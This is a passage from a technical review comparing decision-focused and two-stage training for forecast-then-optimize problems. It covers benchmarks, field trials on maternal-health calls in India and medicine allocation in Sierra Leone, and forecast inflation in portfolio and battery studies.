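Supporters of decision-focused learning can accept all of this and reply that correct models are rare. Travel times depend on roadworks, school holidays and the habits of other drivers, and nobody expects a formula with a few parameters to match the true relationship. Gupta and Huang use the results of Hu and colleagues to argue that if decision-focused training loses most of its advantage when the model is correct, research should concentrate on methods that work when the model is wrong.

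The case for decision-focused training is strongest for models that people must be able to read. A shallow decision tree, which sorts cases with a few yes-or-no questions, is almost certain to be misspecified. Hu and colleagues agree that decision-focused training is valuable here, because it at least aims for the best decisions such a tree can produce.

But decision-focused training isn't always better when the model is misspecified. A seller who wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 9, for example, should still use two-stage training for the first six months. The comparison in the reply is also between two ways of training the same simple model, when the analyst could often choose a more flexible one.

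### What flexible models change

Hu and colleagues tested this alternative on simulated shortest paths across a 5-by-5 grid. The travel cost on each of the 40 roads depended on five features through a fifth-degree polynomial. They trained three kinds of model on 50 to 1,000 past cases, using squared error and SPO+ separately for each kind.

The first model contained all the polynomial terms it needed, and two-stage training had lower regret than SPO+. The second was linear in the five features and therefore wrong. SPO+ had the lower regret for this model, though it was sometimes still high. The third was a kernel model, which can fit almost any smooth curve given enough data. With squared error, its regret approached zero and was only slightly higher than that of the correct polynomial. Training it with SPO+ gave higher regret than training it with squared error.

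An analyst who can use a flexible model may therefore gain more from the flexibility than from decision-focused training. Two-stage training makes flexible models easy to use because it works with any forecasting method, including popular ones, such as gradient boosting, that don't search a fixed family of models for the lowest loss.

However, the experiment's design favours this conclusion in some respects. The true relationship was smooth and had only five features. For the kernel model with more than 500 cases, the researchers had to use an approximate training procedure for SPO+, which may explain part of its higher regret. SPO+ is also only one decision-focused loss, and it has known weaknesses when the model is wrong.

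Flexible models need much more data as the number of features grows. Hu and colleagues prove a regret bound for flexible two-stage forecasts that depends on how smooth the true relationship is. If the relationship has two derivatives and α is 1, the bound shrinks at the rate 1/n^(4/(4 + p)) with p features. Halving the bound takes about 5 times as much data with 5 features and 64 times as much with 20. Elmachtoub and colleagues similarly warn in their 2023 paper that a correct model may need so many parameters that a small, wrong one makes better decisions on a limited sample.

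Nonlinear objectives make the problem harder because a flexible two-stage method must learn how the whole distribution of outcomes varies with the features, or at least the expected value of the objective for every possible decision. Hu and colleagues suggest that learning the decision more directly may be more practical in such problems. They cite random forests (averages over many decision trees) that made significantly better decisions when their training took the optimization problem into account.

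### Telling which situation applies

The theory suggests a test that uses only past data. Elmachtoub and colleagues ran newsvendor simulations with five products and gradually replaced the correct spread of demand with a wrong one. When the model was close to correct, two-stage training did best and regret kept falling as the sample grew. When the model was further off, decision-focused training did better, and the regret of both methods levelled off.

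A firm can't observe this kind of regret directly, because it doesn't know the best decision that its features allow. But it can train a model with each method on 100, 200, 400 and 800 past cases and compare the costs of their decisions on the same held-out cases. The unknown best cost cancels out, so the difference in cost equals the difference in regret. If the model family is correct, the difference shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. If decision-focused training instead keeps a steady lead, the model family is wrong in a way that affects decisions.

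An ordinary test of fit is less useful because it also detects harmless errors, such as a bad forecast for a road that no van would take. A better second check is to train a flexible model for accuracy and compare its decisions with the simple model's on the held-out cases. If the flexible model's decisions cost less, the firm can adopt that model, or use decision-focused training if it needs to keep the simple one.

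Small differences are hard to detect. For the newsvendor who assumes a standard deviation of 5, the order that two-stage training settles on costs about 0.77 a day more than the best order. Daily costs vary so much that it takes about 240 held-out days for the average difference to be at least two standard errors from zero. For the seller who assumes 9 and has 400 days of data, the difference is less than 0.02 a day, and detecting it would take tens of thousands of days. That seller will never find out which method is better, but choosing the wrong one costs only a few units a year.

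## What experiments and field trials show about realized decisions

A firm can learn which of the two training methods suits it by comparing them on its own held-out cases. Researchers have made the same comparison on shared test problems, and two public-health programmes have used decision-focused systems to make real decisions. Only one of the field studies below directly compares the two methods.

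### Seven problems, eleven methods

Early papers used different datasets, which made their results hard to compare, so Mandi and colleagues compared two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods on the same seven problems, all with linear objectives. The ten include SPO+, the Fenchel–Young loss, the quadratic smoothing of Wilder and colleagues, and several ranking losses, which train the model to put a stored list of feasible decisions in the right order.

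One of the problems is the shortest path across a 5-by-5 grid, with 1,000 simulated training cases and 10,000 test cases. A formula generates the cost of each road:

cost = ((s + 3)^deg + 1) · ξ

Here s is a weighted sum of five features and ξ is random noise between 0.5 and 1.5. The forecasting model is always linear, so it has the correct form when the degree is 1. At degree 1, raising s from 0 to 1 raises the average cost from 4 to 5. At degree 8, the same change multiplies the average cost by ten, and no straight line comes close to fitting the relationship.

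Two-stage training had the lowest regret at degree 1, SPO+ was slightly worse, and the other nine methods were considerably worse. At degree 2, two-stage training and SPO+ tied for the lowest regret. From degree 4 upward, the best decision-focused methods beat two-stage training, and at degree 8 nine of the ten did. These results closely follow the theory of misspecification, but the researchers chose the degree, so a delivery firm can't learn from the experiment which degree its own roads resemble.

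The table summarizes the six problems for which the benchmark reports regret. The seventh, choosing the top items from a list, supplies the correct selections but not the true values.

| Problem | Forecasting model | Result for two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on a grid, simulated | linear | best or tied at degrees 1 and 2, behind the leaders from degree 4 |
| Portfolio with a risk limit, simulated | linear | slightly behind SPO+ except at degree 1, ahead of four other methods |
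| Cheapest route across a video-game map | image-recognition network | behind every decision-focused method that ran |
| Scheduling jobs by Irish electricity prices | linear | behind at least four methods, ahead of two ranking losses |
| Knapsack based on the same prices | linear | behind five methods at all three capacities |
| Matching scientific papers by citation | neural network | about level with most methods in two of three versions |

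In the portfolio problem, four methods did worse than two-stage training, including the Fenchel–Young loss and quadratic smoothing. Both were designed for linear constraints, and the portfolio's risk limit is quadratic. On the matching task, every method's regret exceeded 80% of the best achievable value, so even the best methods produced poor matches.

The game-map result is the hardest to explain by misspecification. The network sees an image of the terrain and predicts the cost of crossing each square, which depends on visible features such as water or woodland. Such a network is flexible, and in the earlier grid experiments by Hu and colleagues, using a flexible model removed the advantage of decision-focused training. On the game map, however, two-stage training was clearly worse, and it deteriorated as the map grew from 12 to 30 squares a side. Mandi and colleagues point out that the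 same error per square has more chances to change the route on a larger map. This explains the deterioration but not why the other methods mostly avoided it.

No decision-focused method performed best on every problem. SPO+ was the most consistent, while quadratic smoothing was among the best on matching and among the worst on scheduling. An analyst who picks an unsuitable method can end up with higher regret than two-stage training would have given. Comparing two-stage training with the best of ten rivals, chosen after seeing the results, also makes the rivals look slightly better than they are, because the best of several estimates tends to be too favorable.

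The tuning procedure favored two-stage training in one way and its rivals in another. Mandi and colleagues chose the settings for every method, including two-stage training, by regret on validation cases. This made the two-stage baseline somewhat decision-aware, and so harder to beat than a model tuned purely for accuracy. But two-stage training had only a learning rate to tune, with eight values to try, whereas a full grid for the most adjustable rival has 576 combinations.

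Decision-focused training was also much slower. On the scheduling problem, SPO+ and three other methods took almost 100 times as long per pass through the data as two-stage training. The ranking losses were much faster because they called the solver in only 5% of cases and otherwise reused stored decisions.

The benchmark's main score is relative regret:

(c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)) / c·w*(c)

The score leaves out the predicted cost, ĉ·w*(ĉ), so it does not measure disappointment. Anyone who runs the benchmark has already computed everything needed to measure it.

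Newer benchmarks, such as the tests of LAVA and PEAR described earlier, mostly compare decision-focused methods with each other.

### Training against the worst tie

Some researchers have tried to minimize regret itself by treating training as a bilevel problem. The outer problem is to choose the forecasting model, and the inner problem is to find the best decision under its forecasts. Ties in the inner problem can make a useless model appear to have no regret. Suppose a knapsack has room for one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. If a model predicts zero for both, the two items are equally good under its forecasts. A training procedure that assumes ties break in the planner's favour then counts the better item as the model's choice and records a regret of zero.

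A pessimistic bilevel method makes the opposite assumption and calculates the loss from the worst of the tied decisions, here a regret of 0.5, so the model has to separate the items to lower its loss. Mandi and colleagues describe work by Bucarey and colleagues (2023) that rewrites the pessimistic problem as a single quadratic program. The program is not convex, and Mandi and colleagues consider its scalability a significant challenge. For their own benchmark, they assume that the solver breaks ties by a fixed rule.

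### When data are scarce

All the simulated grid problems had 1,000 training cases, more than many planners have. In an earlier study of delivery routes, a team that included Mandi tried to learn which roads a firm preferred to use. They found no advantage for decision-focused training and blamed the small dataset, which had fewer than 200 cases.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DFF* that scarce data also distort the forecasts themselves. With a small sample, surrogate losses such as SPO+ may not favour the model with the lowest regret. In their shortest-path experiments, forecasts from a model trained on squared error had roughly the same distribution as the true costs, but those from three decision-focused methods deviated significantly.

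Their remedy starts from a model that an analyst has already trained for accuracy. A small network then multiplies each forecast by a correction factor φ, and decision-focused training adjusts only this network:

new forecast = φ(x) · old forecast, with φ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε

With ε = 0.1, a forecast of 30 minutes can move only to between 27 and 33. The limit also caps the loss of accuracy. If d is the number of forecasts in the list ĉ, the root-mean-square error can rise by at most

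ε · ‖ĉ‖ / √d

For forecasts of 30 and 34 minutes, that is about 3.2 minutes. Because the original model stays fixed, the method works with forecasters that gradient descent can't train, including decision trees and simulations.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on network-flow and portfolio problems and on two real ride-hailing tasks in which a company divides a subsidy budget. They report that it consistently led to better decisions than the original models. This is encouraging for a firm that wants to improve an existing system, but the study compared models with and without an extra layer. That layer adds flexibility as well as a different loss, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

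Decision-focused tree models do not always outperform conventional ones either. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Butler and Kwon (2023) in which ordinary gradient boosting, trained on squared error, beat two decision-focused tree methods in some scenarios.

### Replaying the electricity market

Energy storage suits decision-focused learning because profits depend on price differences, as in the earlier Californian example. Mandi and colleagues describe a study in which Sang and colleagues (2022) forecast electricity prices and then scheduled a storage system to buy low and sell high. Training with SPO gave lower regret. Wahdany and colleagues (2023) trained wind-power forecasts to reduce the cost of running a power system.

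According to Yang and colleagues, Beichter and colleagues (2024) obtained significant improvements on a related problem, scheduling a dispatchable feeder. A dispatchable feeder is a section of the local grid that must follow a power schedule announced in advance, typically with help from a battery. Beichter's group took a forecaster trained for accuracy and retrained it on a weighted mixture of squared error and decision loss.

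Such problems are easy to evaluate because market data include the price of every hour, even when the battery was idle, so a researcher can calculate what any schedule would have earned. The calculation assumes that the battery's own trades don't move the price, which is reasonable for a small battery but less so for a large fleet following the same forecasts. It also can't show how a model would perform under market rules or weather patterns that came after the test period. Low regret also doesn't show how much income to expect, which a battery owner with a loan to repay needs to know.

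### A trial with 9,000 mothers

The most direct field evidence comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many stop listening, and 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone to encourage them or sort out problems, but they can't call everyone.

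In *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing whom to call. They count a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses facts such as a woman's age, income and education to predict her chance of being engaged next week in each of four cases, depending on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call.

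An optimizer then uses the probabilities to rank the women by Whittle index, which measures the value of calling a woman as the smallest reward for not calling her that would make the planner indifferent between the two. A woman ranks low if she will keep listening anyway or if a call is unlikely to bring her back. Each week, health workers telephone the highest-ranked women. The model is called a "restless bandit" because a woman's state can change even when nobody calls her.

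Two-stage training fits the probabilities to past behaviour by maximum likelihood. Decision-focused training uses the same network but maximizes an estimate of the engagement its ranking would have produced, calculated from past records. Both models learned from the records of 19,944 women over five weeks.

The researchers drew 9,000 women at random from those eligible and formed three balanced groups of 3,000. One group received no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, health workers spent six weeks calling 300 women a week selected by one of the two models. All three groups continued to get the automated messages, and the researchers kept following them for four weeks after the calls ended.

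The main outcome is the cumulative engagement drop, the total weeks of engagement lost relative to each woman's starting state. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks. The table shows how much of this loss each model prevented. The intervals and the last row are approximations from the published p-values and assume that outcomes varied about equally in all three groups.

| Comparison | Weeks saved | Share of the loss without calls | p-value | 95% interval for the share |
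|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused against no calls | 560 | 31% | 0.024 | 4% to 59% |
| Two-stage against no calls | 181 | 10% | 0.48 | −18% to 39% |
| Decision-focused against two-stage | 379 | 21 points | about 0.13 | −7 to 49 points |

Verma and colleagues emphasize that the decision-focused group improved significantly and the two-stage group did not, but this doesn't establish that the two groups differ. The direct comparison on the main outcome, which the paper does not report, falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The trial therefore favours decision-focused training but is not conclusive. A footnote to the significance tests also refers readers to an erratum. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole five-year project, repeats the 31% and 10% without p-values.

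The review also describes an earlier pilot that gives another reason for caution. It followed 23,003 women for seven weeks and compared the two-stage model with no calls and with calling women in a fixed rotation. The two-stage model reduced engagement drops by 32% relative to no calls (p = 0.044), about the same as the decision-focused model achieved in the later trial. The two-stage model's reduction in that later trial was 10%. The studies had different participants and lengths, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the two-stage model's results differed between the studies by as much as the two training methods differed in the later trial.

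Verma, Mate and colleagues do report significant differences between the methods on some secondary measures. In the two weeks after a call, women chosen by the decision-focused model listened to an average message for 17 seconds longer than in the two weeks before, compared with an increase of about 7 seconds for women chosen by the two-stage model. These before-and-after figures reflect both the effect of the call and which women were chosen. If a model tends to select women who have just listened unusually little for two weeks, the increases will be larger, because some of them would have listened more afterward even without a call.

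The trial is nevertheless a well-designed experiment on training methods. The network, the ranking rule and the number of calls were the same in both groups, so a difference between them can be attributed to training or chance. The trial also measured what the women did, so the result doesn't depend on a model's estimate of its own success.

### Less accurate, better aimed

After the trial, the researchers estimated each woman's true probabilities from her behaviour and compared them with the two models' forecasts. The decision-focused model was less accurate overall, with a mean absolute error of 0.31 against 0.25 for the two-stage model, but slightly more accurate for the women who belonged at the top of the list (0.35 against 0.37). Its weekly list contained 41% of the women who should have been on it, compared with 22% for the two-stage list.

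Supporters of decision-focused learning would hope for this pattern, because the errors were in predictions for women the model would not select for calls. However, the estimates of the truth are rough. At least 1,200 women in each group never received a call, so the researchers could not observe how they would have responded.

The shortage of data on calls may explain part of the result. Only 3% of the week-to-week changes in the training data followed a call, and the model needs those cases to predict what a call achieves. In a separate simulation with 100 women, Verma, Mate and colleagues varied the number of past records per woman from 2 to 200. The advantage of decision-focused training shrank as they added records.

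This finding is in tension with the theory in the previous section, where two-stage training learns faster if the model family is correct, and with the delivery study that found no benefit from decision-focused training with fewer than 200 cases. It doesn't strictly contradict the theory, which doesn't cover restless bandits. The simulation also scores both methods by the type of estimate that decision-focused training maximizes, which could favour that method. Current evidence doesn't support a general rule for or against using decision-focused learning when data are scarce.

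In another simulation, the researchers trained the model for one weekly number of calls and used it with another, and performance fell by up to 6%. That drop is small compared with the sharp rise in regret when Lee and colleagues swapped the start and destination of a route, perhaps because changing the number of calls mainly moves the cut-off in an existing ranking.

### From listening to health

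Engagement with messages matters only if the women learn something useful from them. A follow-up study by Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, *Beyond Listenership* (2025), examined health behaviour. It randomly assigned 34,453 women to a group with decision-focused calls or a control group without calls. The researchers ran the same model on the control group to identify women it would have called. They compared these women with those who received calls, which avoids comparing selected women with unselected ones.

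Interviewers who did not know the assignments tried to reach 3,024 of the women after their babies were born and completed 1,554 interviews. Among women who had received calls, 30.6% were still taking calcium, against 24.4% in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron tablets, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4%. The p-value for iron was 0.098, above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the review calls the improvement significant. Correct answers about the baby's birth weight rose from 76.6% to 83.6% (p = 0.008). The survey also covered other health topics, and the review highlights only these three questions, so one of the smaller differences could easily be chance.

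These results don't test the training method, because no group received calls chosen by a two-stage model, which is trained for accuracy. Such calls, or calls chosen by an experienced health worker, might have done as much good.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone provides free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but supplies reach health facilities only once a quarter. Some clinics run out while others have too much. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) worked with the government to allocate the stock better. Officials had previously relied largely on a spreadsheet, which district pharmacists often overrode, and about 42% of facilities' requests went unfilled.

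The new system has several parts.

1. A random forest predicts demand for each product at each facility. It learns from all facilities together, because the first allocation had at most 37 months of data for any one product at any one place.
2. Where records are poor, the system pulls the forecast toward a simple estimate based on the number of people living nearby.
3. Decision-aware training gives more weight to past cases in which a facility was likely to be short of stock.
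4. An optimizer divides the available stock to minimize expected unmet demand across a range of possible demands.

In *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022) derived the method for setting these weights from an approximation of the decision loss. The method changes only how much each past case counts, so it works with a random forest and needs no gradient through the optimizer. They reported significantly lower unmet demand across 1,040 facilities in their earlier tests.

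The government introduced the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts in the second quarter of 2023, following a randomized schedule. It had already fixed the amounts for the other 11 districts, so the new system could not take stock from them. The analysis covers 312 facilities in the 5 districts and 746 elsewhere. Nobody records patients whom clinics turn away, so Chung and colleagues measured how much medicine patients received. For a given level of demand, each extra unit that reaches a patient who needs it reduces unmet demand by one unit.

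Consumption in the five districts was 19% higher than predicted by a weighted combination of other districts that had followed a similar trend beforehand. The estimated effect is 0.116 on the paper's normalized scale, with a standard error of 0.046. This corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 34% and a p-value of about 0.012, although the paper's text gives the p-value as below 0.01.

With only five districts, an outbreak or a new road in one of them could affect many facilities at once, so Chung and colleagues checked the result in other ways. They found an increase of 21% when they compared facilities on either side of a district border, and 18% when they used data from the whole country to compare the products that the system allocated with 25 that it did not. Estimates ranged from 15% to 27% depending on how they treated missing records. The agreement makes it fairly likely that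 the system increased access to medicines, although the size of the gain is uncertain. The number of stockouts did not change significantly.

The 19% gain is the effect of the whole system, and decision-aware weighting was one part of it. The government replaced its spreadsheet with better forecasts, population data, and an optimizer that accounts for uncertain demand, and it began allocating directly to facilities instead of through districts. Before deployment, Chung and colleagues found that their framework outperformed existing approaches on past data, but no district received the same system with ordinary training. The weighting could therefore account for most of the gain or almost none of it.

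Both field programmes also had the data needed to test for disappointment, meaning whether results fell short of what the model predicted. In Sierra Leone, the demand forecast and planned stock for each facility together imply how much medicine patients should receive. In India, the model's probabilities imply a total number of engaged weeks. Chung and colleagues instead compare actual consumption with an estimate of consumption under the old system, and Verma, Mate and colleagues compare groups of women. The average absolute errors in the Indian study come closest to a check on the forecasts, but they don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

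## What a decision-trained model says about the value of its choice

The trials in India and Sierra Leone measured what the decisions achieved, but not whether the models had predicted those results. Studies of share portfolios and of a battery that trades electricity did examine the forecasts, and they show that a model's estimate of what its choice is worth can become much less reliable while its regret stays low.

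This can happen because regret doesn't depend on the scale of the forecasts. If two funds will return 2% and 1% next month, a model that forecasts 20% and 10% picks the better one and has zero regret, but the modeled value of its choice is ten times the realized value.

SPO+ does respond to the scale of the forecasts, but unevenly. For two options, the loss is the larger of zero and the true gap minus twice the predicted gap. If the true gap between the two funds is 1 point and a model ranks them correctly but predicts a gap of only 0.2 points, the loss is 0.6. Multiplying both forecasts by ten widens the predicted gap to 2 points and reduces the loss to zero, and larger forecasts keep it there. Inflating the forecasts raises the loss only in cases the model ranks wrongly. A predicted gap of 0.2 points in the wrong direction gives a loss of 1.4, and a gap of 2 points gives 5. If a model ranks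 most of its training cases correctly, perhaps because it has overfitted them, inflating its forecasts therefore adds little to its training loss.

### Inflated returns

In *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) trained a linear model with SPO+ to forecast monthly returns for the shares in the Dow Jones index and two sets of exchange-traded funds. They rebalanced each portfolio monthly from 2020 to 2026. The forecasts varied far more widely than either the actual returns or the forecasts of the same model trained on squared error. They conclude that the model's outputs work as scores for ranking assets but are unsuitable as return forecasts.

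Their optimizer maximizes the forecast return minus a penalty for risk and a fee for trading:

r̂·w − λ·wᵀΣw − κ·‖w − w_old‖₁

Here r̂ contains the forecast returns, w is the new portfolio, w_old is the previous one, and Σ contains the covariances of the returns. Multiplying r̂ by ten has the same effect on the decision as dividing both λ and κ by ten, so inflated forecasts reduce the relative weight of risk and trading costs. This may be why turnover, the share of the portfolio replaced each month, stayed near 95% on the Dow shares as the researchers raised λ from 0.1 to 50. But inflated forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because the portfolio based on accuracy-trained forecasts had a turnover of about 93%.

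The portfolios built on inflated forecasts didn't consistently earn more either. With λ at 0.1, the SPO+ portfolio of Dow shares lost 0.3% a year, while the one trained for accuracy gained 3.1%. SPO+ did better on one set of funds (11.1% against −4.1%) and worse on the other (1.4% against 9.3%). Wang and Hasuike don't settle whether the inflation and turnover are inherent in SPO-based training or result from their choice of model and penalties.

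Decision-focused training also changes which assets a model overestimates. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, trained a neural network to forecast the next day's returns using a mixture of two losses:

α · regret + (1 − α) · squared error

As α increased, forecasts became too high for the shares the optimizer bought and too low for those it left out. When the model was trained on squared error alone, the errors fluctuated around zero for both groups. When it was trained on regret alone, its forecasts for the most heavily held shares were 0.5 to 1.5 too high throughout the test period. Even if these figures are percentages, forecasts that are 0.5% too high each day would make a fund that earned nothing appear to more than triple in a year.

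This pattern is particularly harmful to the modeled value, which depends only on the forecasts for the shares in the portfolio. Lee, Jeon and colleagues call the biases "features, not flaws" because they accompany better portfolios. That defence is reasonable if the investor only has to choose among shares, but an investor deciding whether to move savings into the fund, or how much to borrow for it, needs to know the return itself.

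They attribute the bias to the way regret weights forecast errors. For an investor who can borrow and sell short without limit, the gradient of the portfolio's realized value is

Σ⁻¹(μ − μ̂) / (2λ)

where μ contains the true returns and μ̂ the forecasts. This gradient becomes zero only when the forecasts equal the true returns, so the formula alone doesn't account for a lasting bias. The limits on real portfolios seem a more likely cause. An investor who can't borrow or sell short will put the whole fund into one share once its forecast is far enough ahead, and raising that forecast further changes neither the decision nor the regret. The portfolios fit this explanation. When no share could exceed a fifth of the fund, the model trained on regret alone always held exactly five shares, the minimum possible, while the accuracy-trained model held between six and eight on average.

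### A price level that training barely determines

The battery study shows how a decision loss can leave one feature of a forecast almost free. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, consider a battery on the Indian electricity market that buys power in cheap quarter-hours, sells it in expensive ones, and ends each day with as much charge as it had at the start. Suppose all of the day's prices rise by k. A battery that lost no energy would sell exactly as much as it bought, so the increase would cancel out. A real battery has to buy more than it sells, and its profit changes by

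−k · (1 − η) · T

Here η is the share of energy that survives charging and discharging, 0.85 in the study, and T is the energy charged during the day, about 5 megawatt-hours (MWh). A rise of Rs 1,000 per MWh in every price therefore lowers the day's profit by only about Rs 750, compared with the roughly Rs 18,000 a day the battery would earn with perfect foresight. The price level is weakly identified, meaning that the training loss hardly changes with it.

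The loss varies slightly with the forecast price level and is lowest above the true level. SPO+ compares the perfect-foresight schedule with the best schedule for a forecast whose error has been doubled. The doubled errors create price differences that don't exist, so the second schedule trades too much, charging 5.25 MWh a day compared with 5.04 under perfect foresight. A higher price level makes the lost energy more expensive, which discourages the extra trades. For forecasts from an ordinary regression, the loss was lowest with every price raised by Rs 573 per MWh, but this reduced the loss by only about Rs 18 out of about Rs 5,500. When Mukherjee and Panda added squared error to the loss with a weight of 1, the best forecast was only Rs 34 too high on average.

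The linear model, trained on SPO+ plus squared error and refitted every 28 days, overshot by far more than that. The table shows how much it overestimated the average price during the first year, and its regret for a 1-megawatt battery. A lakh is 100,000 rupees.

| Training steps per refit | Price level too high by (Rs per MWh) | Regret (Rs lakh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,449 | 6.60 |
| 500 | 1,184 | 4.88 |
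| 2,000 | 606 | 4.62 |
| 5,000 | 427 | 4.58 |

Most of the error at 150 steps came from stopping too early, because gradient descent moves slowly where the loss is nearly flat. Between 500 and 5,000 steps, the level error fell by almost two-thirds, but regret fell by only 6%. An analyst who watched only regret would have had little reason to continue training. Even after 5,000 steps, regret was slightly above 4.45, the regret of the ordinary regression from which training started.

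Inflated prices can lower the modeled value. For this battery, they lower it by around Rs 1,800 a day at the 150-step error, because the battery buys more energy than it sells. Mukherjee and Panda also describe a fleet of electric vehicles that must buy one unit of energy in either of two periods. The actual prices are 5 and 10, and the forecast is 12 and 17. The fleet correctly buys in the first period, so its regret and SPO+ loss are both zero, but its expected bill is 12 and its actual bill is 5. A forecast of 1 and 6 would lead to the same purchase with an expected bill of 1.

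### When clipping turns a harmless error into regret

An error in a weakly identified direction can start to affect decisions if someone alters the forecast after training. The Indian market has capped prices at Rs 10,000 per MWh since April 2023, so an operator might cut any higher forecast down to the cap. Clipping cannot make the forecast less accurate, but it can remove the price difference that makes a trade worthwhile.

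In Mukherjee and Panda's two-period example, a battery that loses no energy can buy one unit in the first period and sell it in the second, at a total trading cost of 4. The actual prices are 5 and 10, the forecast prices are 7 and 14, and the cap is 10.

| | Forecast | Mean squared error | Decision | Modeled profit | Realized profit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 7, 14 | 10 | trade | 3 | 1 | 0 |
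| After clipping | 7, 10 | 2 | stay idle | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The profit predicted from the unclipped forecast is three times the actual profit, but the forecast leads to the right decision. Clipping removes the shortfall by making the modeled and realized profits agree, but it creates regret because the battery misses the trade. A low SPO+ loss does not reveal this problem, because the loss is already zero for the unclipped forecast.

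In the first year, the 150-step model's regret exceeded the regression's by 2.07 lakh. The high price level and the clipping together accounted for 1.59 lakh of that. Clipping added almost no regret on days when it affected less than a quarter of the forecast prices. Beyond that point it added substantial regret, because it began to remove the peaks that determine when the battery sells.

### Three ordinary forecasts against five decision-focused variants

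Mukherjee and Panda then tested five decision-focused variants on 1,158 later days, from July 2023 to August 2026. They compared these with a regression, gradient boosting, a LASSO (a regression that drops weak predictors), and the simple average of these three forecasts. The average had the lowest regret, at 2.43 lakh a year. The best decision-focused variant, a neural network trained with SPO+, had a regret of 2.90 lakh, and the others had between 3.09 and 3.50. The difference of 0.47 lakh between the average and the neural network (95% interval 0.34 to 0.59) is about 0.7% of the perfect-foresight profit. The average also beat the neural network for all eight battery designs they tried.

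Forecast inflation doesn't explain this result, because by then the linear model's level error had shrunk to less than Rs 100 per MWh. The comparison also mixes the effect of the training loss with the effect of the model. The average combines three kinds of forecaster, while the linear SPO+ variants had only the regression's inputs. The linear SPO+ variants did about as well as that regression, the neural network did better than it by 0.28, and a variant trained with the Fenchel–Young loss did worse by 0.33.

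Mukherjee and Panda arrived at the average and the LASSO through earlier exploratory work on the same data, so they regard the test as fair to the decision-focused variants but not as independent evidence for the average. On 53 further days, when 62% of prices were at the cap, the plain regression had the lowest regret (2.67 against 2.90 for the average), and the average was significantly better than only one of the five variants. They did not replicate other published decision-focused methods for batteries, and larger networks might do better. A German test produced the same ranking, but the gap between the average and the best decision-focused variant could be due to chance.

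### Scores on past decisions are optimistic too

A firm that distrusts its model's forecasts could instead report what the model's decisions would have cost in the past. Decision-focused training already calculates this figure, since it is the score that training minimizes. But minimizing the figure makes it optimistic, because the optimizer's curse also applies to choosing among models. Training compares a huge number of possible models and keeps the one whose decisions look cheapest on the recorded cases, partly because they fit chance features of those cases.

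*Optimizer's Information Criterion* derives the size of the effect for costs that vary smoothly with the model's parameters. With n past cases, the true average cost exceeds the average on those cases by approximately

−(1/n) · E[∇h · IF]

The gradient ∇h describes how one case's cost changes with the parameters. The influence function, IF, describes how that case moved the parameters during fitting. If a case pulls the parameters in a direction that lowers its own cost, the product is negative and the past score is too good. For a correct probability model fitted by maximum likelihood, the formula reduces to the number of parameters divided by n. More flexible models therefore tend to have more optimistic scores.

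The earlier newsvendor example has 100 days of records and normally distributed demand with a standard deviation of 10. By this formula, the past score of decision-focused training is about 0.24 a day too low. Half of that gap is the regret of the chosen order, and the other half is the amount by which the score falls below the cost of the best order. For two-stage training with the correct spread, the gap is about 0.13.

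Less optimism doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* includes an example with two correlated assets and a model that wrongly treats them as uncorrelated. Two-stage training has the less optimistic score, but it leads to holdings of 0.21 and 0.42, while decision-focused training finds the best holdings, 0.04 and 0.41.

Optimism also distorts the choice between a bold method and a cautious one. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 past cases, the researchers varied how strongly the optimizer guarded against errors in the data. The uncorrected score ranked no protection as best, while the corrected score identified the level of protection that was actually best.

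Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, show how the same overfitting can distort the forecasts. Regret on a past case compares the decision taken with the best decision in hindsight, which may have been lucky. Suppose three routes each average 30 minutes. One always takes 30, while the other two are equally likely to be faster or slower, independently of each other. The steady route is as good a choice as the others on average, but it is the fastest only when both of them are slow, which happens on one morning in four. Schutte and colleagues argue that training therefore updates the forecasts for variable options more often and neglects those for steady ones.

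They also describe a coffee stand that each day turns its chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate. In their example, the records contain only cold days, when hot chocolate earned the most, and hot days, when ice cream did. Any forecast that ranks cookies below the winner on every recorded day has zero regret. The model can then badly underestimate what cookies would earn on mild days, when they may be the best choice.

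Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that are less sensitive to such accidents. One replaces each case's recorded costs with an average over cases with similar features, and another uses an optimizer that allows for errors in the estimated costs. On three test problems, the new losses generally lowered regret on new cases with both decision-focused methods they tried, without lengthening each pass through the data. Schutte and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary regret already favours the right model when data are unlimited, so the benefit should be greatest when data are scarce or noisy. The new losses still target regret and do not force the forecasts to have the right scale.

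### Repairs during training

The simplest fix is to add squared error to the decision loss, which penalizes errors in level and scale even where the decision doesn't depend on them. In the battery problem, Mukherjee and Panda prove that the best level is then within (1 − η)·T_max/λ of the level that minimizes squared error alone, where T_max is the most the battery can charge in a day and λ is now the weight on squared error.

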